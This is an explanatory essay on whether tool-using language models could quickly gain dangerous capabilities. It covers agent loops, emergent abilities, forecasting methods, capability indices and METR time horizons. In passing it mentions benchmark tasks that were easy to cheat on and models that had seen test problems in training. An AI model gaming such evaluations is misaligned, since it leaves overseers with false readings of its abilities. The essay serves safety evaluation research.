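# Whether a language model could quickly acquire dangerous capabilities through coding and tool use

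## The question, and how a tool-using model works

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. On its own, it cannot look up the time, run the code it writes or send an email. Developers make such actions possible by connecting the model to other software. The model writes a request, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. Coding assistants work this way, and so do systems that search the web or operate a browser.

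The same arrangement worries people who study the risks of AI. If a model can already run code, search and operate other software, an improvement in one skill, such as finding faults in programs, might soon give it several new abilities. Some of these might be dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and the model might have them before anyone has tested for them. How likely this is depends a good deal on how such systems work.

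### One turn of the loop

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as "a function interface to a computer program that runs externally" to the model, where the model generates the call and its arguments. The paper sorts tools by what they do. Perception tools fetch information (a clock), action tools change something (posting to a website), and computation tools work something out (a calculator). A search engine both computes and perceives. The definition is broad enough to include another language model, or even a request to the user, as *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024) notes. The code interpreter matters most for the present question because a model that writes programs can use it to attempt almost anything a program can do.

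The model receives only a description of each tool in its prompt. In *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), this description consists of the tool's name, a note on what it does and a list of the parameters it accepts. The function itself runs outside the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and other systems follow much the same pattern. In a harmless example, a librarian with a spreadsheet of loans asks for a program that lists the overdue books.

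1. The program around the model assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the librarian's request.
2. The model's output is a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool (here, one that runs commands) and gives its arguments (here, a short program to run on the spreadsheet).
3. The surrounding program runs the command, often inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts access to files and the network. The librarian's program crashes, because the dates in the spreadsheet put the day first and the code took 23 for a month.
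4. The surrounding program appends the error message to the prompt and sends the whole record back to the model. The model now produces a corrected version, along with a small test: one book due yesterday, one due tomorrow, one already back on the shelf.
5. The test fails on the returned book. That result goes into the record too, and a third version passes.
6. The model produces an ordinary message to the librarian in place of a tool call, and the turn ends.

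The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, did not change during the loop. All the improvement between the first version and the third came from text that the loop added to the prompt. In the simpler pattern that Wang and colleagues describe, the tool's result replaces the call in the middle of a sentence, so a weather lookup becomes the word "sunny". That is enough for fetching a fact, but Codex keeps both the call and its output, so a later attempt can build on an earlier failure.

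Bolin writes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The context window, the most text a model can process at once, limits how long the record can grow. When the record gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The final message often matters less than the code Codex has left on the user's machine.

### Agents, and what a score measures

The scaffold (many writers say "harness") is the program around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and loop. An agent is a language model that runs in such a loop, acting through tools, reading the results and generating the next step from them. On Wang and colleagues' reading, a model with only a calculator is arguably not an agent, since it neither perceives its surroundings nor acts on them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's test score measures the scaffold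 and the model together.

A model with the same weights can score badly in a plain chat window and well in a good scaffold, which makes its capabilities harder to test. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the best a model can do, using prompts, tools, scaffolds, computing budget or fine-tuning (light further training). The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a test and the performance a better setup would bring out.

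Simply trying again is one of the cheapest forms of elicitation, and pass@k measures what it buys: the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, print one programming problem that their model solved about once in 200 attempts. With 100 attempts the formula gives roughly a 39% chance of at least one success. In practice nobody knows $p$, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased answer, so they generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ that pass, and average over all problems the quantity

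$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible batches of $k$ attempts in which every attempt failed. The model tested was an early version of Codex, very weak by present standards. It solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

Repeated attempts help only if something can recognise a successful one. A further-trained version of the model solved 77.5% of the problems when unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) chose from 100 attempts. When the researchers could submit only one attempt, and chose the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5%. Repetition therefore helps most where checking is quick and easy, which is true of software but mostly not of a laboratory procedure that takes a week.

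A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, and a high test score alone doesn't show that a model has one. Carter Musheno, writing in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, counts a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". On this view, the danger depends on who is using the model. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment is more useful to a state that already has the engineers than to a person without centrifuges, who could do little with it.

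### Where the worry comes from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper by Anderljung and colleagues, is an early full statement of this concern. They described an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", in which dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. They gave several reasons. Particular abilities had appeared quite suddenly in larger models, though they acknowledged that other researchers disputed this. The range of things a general-purpose model might do is too large to test exhaustively. People also keep improving models after release through fine-tuning, better prompts, external tools, and programs built around the model, which the paper calls post-deployment enhancements. They argued that a model's abilities might vary with its tools, as a carpenter's do, even if the underlying model hardly changes. They added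 that models could perhaps learn to make their own tools.

The paper's evidence about tools was modest. Its main example was that a model performs much better with a calculator, a search engine and a few demonstrations than without them. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities as severe as those they were worried about. They forecast such capabilities and gave a reason to test models before those capabilities emerged.

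Later that year Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, widened the idea to post-training enhancements, which are any improvements made after the main training run. They measured the benefit of an enhancement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Their most relevant finding for speed is that the fine-tuning an enhancement needs typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and some enhancements need none, so many more people can improve a leading model than can train one. They suggested starting protective measures at a capability level below the one judged dangerous, as a safety buffer for enhancements nobody has invented yet.

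Companies were meanwhile looking for rules that would tell them when to act. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, dates the first major discussion of such thresholds to late 2023. A tripwire capability is one that, once a model has it, obliges the developer to have strong safeguards in place or else to delay. He proposed six:

- advising a non-expert through the making and release of a chemical or biological weapon
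- strengthening a state's programme for such weapons
- raising a middling state's cyber operations to the level of the best
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- making professional persuasion far cheaper
- automating AI research itself

The last capability is closest to the worry that one ability could lead to others, because faster AI research could produce the other five with little time to prepare. Karnofsky called the list a sketch and disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic. Companies have still adopted the general idea, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in the policies of nine of them.

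### The argument in four premises

Put together, the worry comes to this:

1. Abilities can arrive abruptly. A model lacks one, its successor has it, and the earlier scores gave no warning.
2. Code and tools turn one ability into others without retraining.
3. Some of those other abilities are dangerous.
4. The whole process can outrun testing.

The argument depends on some of its claims more than others. If abilities grow smoothly, a model could still pass a dangerous level between two rounds of tests, and Davidson and colleagues' case for a safety buffer requires only that enhancements be cheap, not that abilities jump suddenly. If tools do not convert one ability into others, little of the argument remains except that better models can do more. The claim about testing compares how fast abilities grow with how fast tests can find them, so faster or more thorough tests could make it false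 even if the rest of the argument is true.

### What "acquire" and "quickly" can mean

People use "acquire" for at least four different events. First, a tool may reveal an ability the model already had. For example, a model that can write a correct sorting program may still make mistakes when it sorts ten thousand names in plain text, and running the program in an interpreter removes those mistakes. Second, an agent may assemble an ability during a task, for example by reading the manual of an unfamiliar program and writing code by trial and error until it can operate the program. Third, the agent may store that ability as a file of instructions and code for later runs to load. Without the file, the ability is lost once the run ends and its record is gone. Storing an ability this way doesn't change the model's weights, but anyone can copy the file. Fourth, developers may train an ability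 into a model, for example by fine-tuning it on solutions that passed an automatic check, and the model then needs no file to use it.

The distinction matters for both blame and method. If an ability is revealed, the earlier test was too weak, because better elicitation would have found it. If an agent assembles the ability over a long run, no test of the bare model will find it, and a test of the agent will find it only if the testers allow the time and the tools. Stored abilities are harder to test for, because the relevant file may not exist until after the test. Training produces a new model, which gives the developer an obvious occasion to test again.

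"Quickly" is just as ambiguous. It can mean within one run, which takes minutes or hours, so only live monitoring can catch a problem. It can mean after release without retraining, as users build better scaffolds over weeks or months. Tests before release are poorly suited to catching this, and *Deployment Corrections* (2023) warns that it may not be feasible to assess the risks from later improvements to a deployed model before release. It can also mean between one model version and the next, where developers control the timing and can test before they release. Evidence for speed in one sense is not evidence for the others. For example, an agent repairing a program in ten minutes doesn't show how soon its successor will be able to design one from scratch.

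### Why the conversion might be slow

Many people who accept that tools help still expect the step from general skill to dangerous capability to be slow. One reason is that a code interpreter can work out the consequences of what a model has learned or looked up, but it cannot supply unpublished measurements or the feel for a technique that experts gain through practice. Enhancements also often help in only one domain, as Davidson and colleagues stress; learning to use a calculator improves little besides arithmetic. Wang and colleagues found little gain from tools on translation or summarising, where the tool is usually another neural network with no great advantage over the model calling it.

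Physical work is a harder obstacle to overcome. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial it also cites, with 153 participants, access to AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Either the advantage in writing protocols did not carry over to laboratory work, or the effect was too small for a trial of that size to detect. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

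Agents can also be unreliable at carrying out tasks. An agent works over many steps, each of which changes the situation for the next, so mistakes can spread and compound, as Anthropic notes. As a result, an agent that handles every part of a job fairly well may still fail at the job as a whole.

These obstacles vary by field. An attack on a computer network requires no reagents or manual skill, and CSIS expects AI to advance faster in hacking than in biology, partly because developers focus training on skills that are easy to check. An attacker may still lack knowledge of the target, and the agent will still make errors. Repeated attempts can make up for some errors, but a failed attempt on a defended network may alert the defenders.

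## Whether new abilities appear suddenly

The idea that abilities can appear suddenly comes from experiments with language models from 2020 to 2022. Wei and colleagues collected these experiments in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and most researchers still use their definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against model size, scores stay near random guessing up to some point and then rise well above it.

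Three-digit addition is one of the clearest cases of an ability appearing suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts earlier results in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, fell smoothly as models grew. Developers could therefore predict their next model's loss, but not whether it could add. However, these figures include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so some of the suddenness may just be a gap in the measurements.

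Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities across several families of models. Some techniques for improving performance also worked only at scale. Instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) and writing out intermediate steps brought large gains, but only in models with more than about 100 billion parameters. If the same holds for tools, a scaffold that doesn't help a small model might greatly improve a larger successor, and testers who tried it only on the small model would underestimate it.

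### Scoring without partial credit

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, all of them must be right, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance $P$ of completing the whole task is

$$P = p^n.$$

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance of 8 in a row | Chance of 32 in a row |
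|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 72% |

From top to bottom, the chance per step rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of completing 32 steps rises from under one in a thousand to nearly three in four. An examiner who gives marks for each correct step sees steady progress, while one who marks only finished answers sees none for a long time and then most of the improvement at once. At 32 steps, raising $p$ by 1% of its value multiplies $P$ by about 1.4.

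Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the arithmetic of the GPT-3 family. They replaced accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct the model's answer, and reported that the curves became smooth. They also generated more test problems, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred problems. On the larger tests, the small models scored above chance and improved steadily with size. Finally, they deliberately produced similar jumps in image-recognition networks, which shows that the design of an experiment can create a jump.

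Berti and colleagues are not persuaded. Their best objection is that edit distance counts wrong tokens and ignores the size of the numerical error. If the right sum is 9,724 and the model answers 2,724, only one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some results on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks gradual. They are less convincing about the cut-off for calling a jump emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues required the full range of scores to be more than 100 times the median difference between models, and Berti and colleagues would also accept values from 20 to 100. But their own example of an obvious jump, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has a value of 8.5, which is too low even for the looser cut-off.

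The two sides partly address different questions. A model's score on a whole task can rise from 10% to nearly 100% over a tenfold increase in size while its performance on every step improves steadily, so someone who measured the steps could predict the steep rise. For safety, the whole-task score is often the one that matters, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure of interest may be inherently discontinuous in many settings that matter for policy. The reply from Schaeffer and colleagues is therefore reassuring only where someone has worked out which steps matter and tested them in advance.

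### What survives the reply

Some jumps remain even when the scoring gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already found a few, in modular arithmetic, periodic table questions, French–English translation and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. Snell and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and still saw the ability emerge.

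Chance during training may explain part of this. Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In experiments from 2026 that Berti and colleagues describe, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, changing only the seed. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs fell into two groups, those that had learnt the task and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, although the typical result changed abruptly. They found similar groups using a continuous score when they partly reset two open models and retrained them with 80 seeds.

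A leading developer can't train its largest model hundreds of times. If the result carries over to large models, the abilities that come out of each training run depend partly on chance, and a curve through a few runs may look smooth or abrupt by luck. Two developers using the same recipe might even get models with different abilities. However, the experiments used models far below the frontier, and repeating them with frontier models would cost too much.

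Gu and colleagues (2025) found another kind of threshold by mixing invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the model learnt almost none of them, even after training had covered each fact thousands of times. They explain this by limited capacity: training uses the model's capacity on whatever reduces the loss most, and rare facts are not worth the room until the model is large enough. In their theory, the frequency $f$ at which a fact must appear falls with model size $M$ as

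$$f \sim M^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ describes how fast the loss on web text falls with size. Doubling the model more than halves the required frequency. Specialist knowledge that appears rarely in the training data could therefore arrive fairly abruptly in a larger model, but at a size that researchers could in principle calculate.

Other researchers have looked for reorganisation inside the model during training. Li and colleagues found that the test results of a model with 7 billion parameters kept improving long after its loss had levelled off. As this happened, the routes that inputs took through the network became more consistent, which tracked the improvement much better than the loss did. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim that a model of 3.6 million parameters, which they trained on Shakespeare, changed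 abruptly when its output turned from fragments into words. The change did not show in the loss curve. This evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and one text. Some of their measures also count correct words, and a model that writes letter by letter gets a word right only if every letter is right, so all-or-nothing scoring may again be creating the jump.

Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, found no sharp transitions in the public scores of two collections of open models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, on any of twelve benchmarks. Scores changed gradually, and on some of the harder benchmarks they fell beyond a certain model size. But pooling models from many developers would blur any jumps that happen at different sizes in different families, much as the share of successful seeds rises smoothly even though each run either succeeds or fails.

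Even if every score rose smoothly, what people can do with a model might still change suddenly. Suppose a clerk uses a model to fill in forms. When it gets nine forms in ten right, she has to check them all and saves little time. When it gets 999 in 1,000 right, she stops checking, so her time no longer limits how many forms the office can process. Her job changed at the point when she stopped checking, even though the model's error rate fell steadily. For a dangerous task, the corresponding point would be when a user no longer needs an expert to catch the model's mistakes.

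### Predicting an ability before it appears

Sudden abilities would matter much less if developers could predict them. Extrapolation works fairly well once some models score above chance on a task. OpenAI reported that it could predict some of GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, though it did not publish the full method and acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. It is difficult to predict an ability that every existing model seems to lack.

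One approach is to sample answers from a model until one passes, which can detect success rates far too low for an ordinary test to measure. Hu and colleagues (2023) did this and found a smooth trend where measured accuracy was zero. However, they worked with models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, so their result may not extend to larger ones.

Snell and colleagues found that an ability appeared in weaker models when they were fine-tuned on the task than when they were only prompted, and in still weaker models when they were fine-tuned on more examples. They could therefore measure how the point at which the ability appeared moved as the number of examples shrank, and extrapolate to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

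They describe a model's score with a line that is flat at first and then bends upwards:

$$\text{score} = B + A\max(E-L,\,0).$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, $B$ is the score from guessing, $A$ is the slope after the bend, and $E$ is the loss at which the ability appears. A second equation describes how $E$ depends on the number $D$ of fine-tuning examples:

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\gamma}+C.$$

They fitted $k$, $\gamma$ and $C$ on checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) of a model with 3 billion parameters, which still scored at or near chance with prompting. They then checked the prediction on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

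The method worked on all four benchmarks, but how early it could predict emergence varied. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it predicted emergence from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; 2.3 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical; and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite a 2022 estimate that the compute for large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a factor of 4.3 would give roughly nineteen months of warning, and a factor of 1.9 about eight.

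Predictions from weaker models than these often failed. On MMLU, the method needed models trained with at least about $10^{22}$ operations. On GSM8K, one failed prediction fell between two successful ones, probably because of noise. Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would emerge at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model that large to test this.

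The method is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, so testers must already know which ability they are looking for, and they would have to train a model to perform the dangerous task. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills. The method also depends on loss being a good guide to ability, which it sometimes isn't. Elhady and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same model further on Basque, one of them with some English mixed in. The two reached almost the same loss on Basque text, but only the version trained with English suddenly gained eight percentage points on the test questions.

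### Forecasts for agents, and what 2026 showed

By early 2025, agents could already complete some realistic tasks, so forecasting their progress meant extending a curve that had begun to rise. Pimpale and colleagues first fitted a straight line relating a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that rating to the score on each agent benchmark. On older data from 38 models, this method missed the scores of leading models by about 9.5 percentage points (the root-mean-square error), compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the release date.

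They used it to forecast three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software projects; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises; and RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches the human experts.

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold, January 2026 | Best scaffold, January 2026 | Date of a high score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
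| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best scaffolds. With the simple scaffold, the forecast is that models will reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified almost two years later. Pimpale and colleagues had seen this elicitation gap in a single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

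The coding forecast is hard to check because the benchmark was flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The audited problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so about 16% of all its problems were faulty. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score not much above 84%, slightly below the forecast of 87%, and a model that had memorised solutions could score higher. A score close to the forecast would be weak evidence of whether coding skill had grown as expected.

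Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in April only to selected partners, provides an indirect check on the forecast for research engineering. On Anthropic's own set of AI research tasks, the model passed the levels that Anthropic equates with four and eight hours of work on every task, and the forty-hour level on two-thirds of them. The release came eight months before the date when Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the experts on RE-Bench. The tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but it fits their warning that the forecasts, which left out the gains from models that use more computing on each answer, might be too conservative.

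### A steady index and sudden benchmarks

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who sat different tests. The index places each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so models can be compared without all being tested on the same benchmarks.

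In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The pace has been fairly steady since then. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists scores of 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year.

Scores on single benchmarks rose much more abruptly over the same period. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected the problems between the two dates and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can hardly account for most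 of a rise that large. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose faster still. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the context.

Steady growth in the index and sudden growth on a benchmark are what item response theory would lead one to expect. In its usual form, the chance $q$ that a model with ability $C$ solves a problem of difficulty $D$ is

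$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(C-D)}},$$

where $s$ sets how steeply the score rises. Take $s=0.4$ as an illustration. A model 7.5 points below the difficulty of a benchmark then scores about 5%, and one 7.5 points above it scores about 95%. With abilities rising by 15 points a year, the benchmark goes from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in twelve months. A year before that, the expected score would have been about 0.01%, which a test of fifty problems would almost certainly have shown as zero.

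The index can also hide a jump in a single field. In a plain average of forty benchmarks, a rise from 0% to 90% on one adds only 2.25 points. The Epoch index is more sophisticated than an average, but it still describes each model with one number, as if all its skills rose together. If a developer's training improves hacking much more than other skills, an index of cyber skills alone could rise sharply while the general index stays close to its trend and gives little warning.

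Anthropic found that progress sped up even on a general capability index. It built its own version of Epoch's index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fitted one straight line to scores before a chosen date and another to scores after it, using only Anthropic models that had set a new high for the company. The second line, which ran up to Mythos Preview, was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which of three earlier models marked the dividing date.

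That range is wide because only a few models lie on each line and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the new model look stronger or weaker. It also repeated the fit at past release dates, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

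Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration by speeding up its own research. It interviewed the people responsible and traced the gains to human work, but it kept the details confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge the claim. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, partly because new ideas still need computing power for large-scale tests. The slope also reflects only the research that led to Mythos Preview, so it does not show how much the model would speed up work on its successors.

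Anthropic did not know whether the faster pace would continue. Epoch's public index, which is not directly comparable with Anthropic's scores, rose by only about 16 points a year up to September 2026, close to its earlier rate. If the acceleration was real, it was either limited to Anthropic's models and benchmarks or too brief to change the industry-wide trend.

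## How small gains in reliability become large gains on long tasks

The relation $P=p^n$, for a task whose $n$ steps must all go right, also gives the longest task, in steps, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^H=s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Chance that each step succeeds | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
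|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |

When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% would add only 0.9 points to a score on single steps, but it would make the horizon about ten times longer.

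*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concluded that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A model that completes 8-step tasks half the time must raise its accuracy per step from 91.7% to 95.8% to complete 16-step tasks half the time. Each further doubling in length takes about half the increase of the one before. These figures assume that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues tested how far real models depart from these assumptions.

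### Carrying out a plan

To test whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan them or because they make mistakes while carrying them out, researchers gave the models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and gave the new total.

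In one experiment, seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters did a task over many turns without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, whereas a model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would have had about an even chance of getting through 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

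Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, partly because the record was getting longer. To separate this from the effect of the model's own mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the record had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. They did worse the more errors the record contained, and making models larger did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They explain it by saying that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a run of wrong totals is likely to be followed by another wrong total.

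Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right, or because the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the record. The effect may therefore matter less for newer models that reason this way, though the paper also reports it in more realistic agent tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website.

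In another experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Even very large models managed no more than about six without written reasoning, but when reasoning in writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the formula holds, 120 steps corresponds to an accuracy of 99.81% per step and 2,176 steps to 99.99%. In a test of 1,000 single steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro would make about two errors and GPT-5 probably none, so testers could easily miss the difference, even though it lets GPT-5 complete tasks eighteen times as long.

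The exact numbers don't apply to agents' ordinary work, where steps vary in difficulty and the plan may change halfway. A model with a code interpreter would also complete this task with a few lines of code.

### Checking and retrying

An agent that tests its own code can recover from some of its errors. Suppose it notices a failed step with probability $d$ and tries the step again, as many times as necessary. The step succeeds if the first attempt works, or if the attempt fails, the agent notices, and a later attempt works. If $q$ is the overall chance of success, then

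$$q=p+(1-p)\,d\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)d}.$$

With $p=d=0.9$, the chance of success per step rises from 0.9 to about 0.989 and the 50% horizon from about 7 steps to about 63, even though the agent is no better at the step itself. At the same $p$, the horizon is about 13 steps if the agent notices only half its errors and about 620 if it notices 99% of them.

This arithmetic is illustrative, and no one has measured an agent that behaves exactly this way. It assumes that errors are independent, so a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. It also assumes that the agent can undo every failed step, that its checks never reject good work, and that it has unlimited time. If the agent can retry each step only once, the horizon falls from 63 steps to about 36.

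The most doubtful assumption is that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has had the same agents attempt the same software tasks several times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that in 83% of these sets of attempts, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model that assumed attempts were independent and tasks of the same length were equally hard predicted about 60%. An agent that has failed a task is therefore more likely to fail it again than that model predicts. These results are for whole tasks, but the same probably applies to many steps within a task, since an agent that misreads its instructions once may well misread them again.

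The value of $d$ also depends on the work. An error that crashes a program is obvious, but a program that lists the wrong library books as overdue may still pass a test if the same model wrote both and repeated its misunderstanding in the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examined samples of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. The newer models still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

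### Measuring length in human time

The number of steps in a task such as fixing a bug can't be counted exactly, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its second task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. Professionals typically make about four attempts at each task in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 29% of the tasks, it lacked valid timings and used an expert's estimate.

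The agents then attempt the tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success $P$ to the human time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t.$$

The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $P$ is one half. A two-hour horizon means the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent itself may need much less time, or more.

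| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which replaced the original suite of 170 tasks. The revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and changed or removed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. It raised METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by about half an hour. METR later corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*).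 The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was fourteen and a half hours before the correction.

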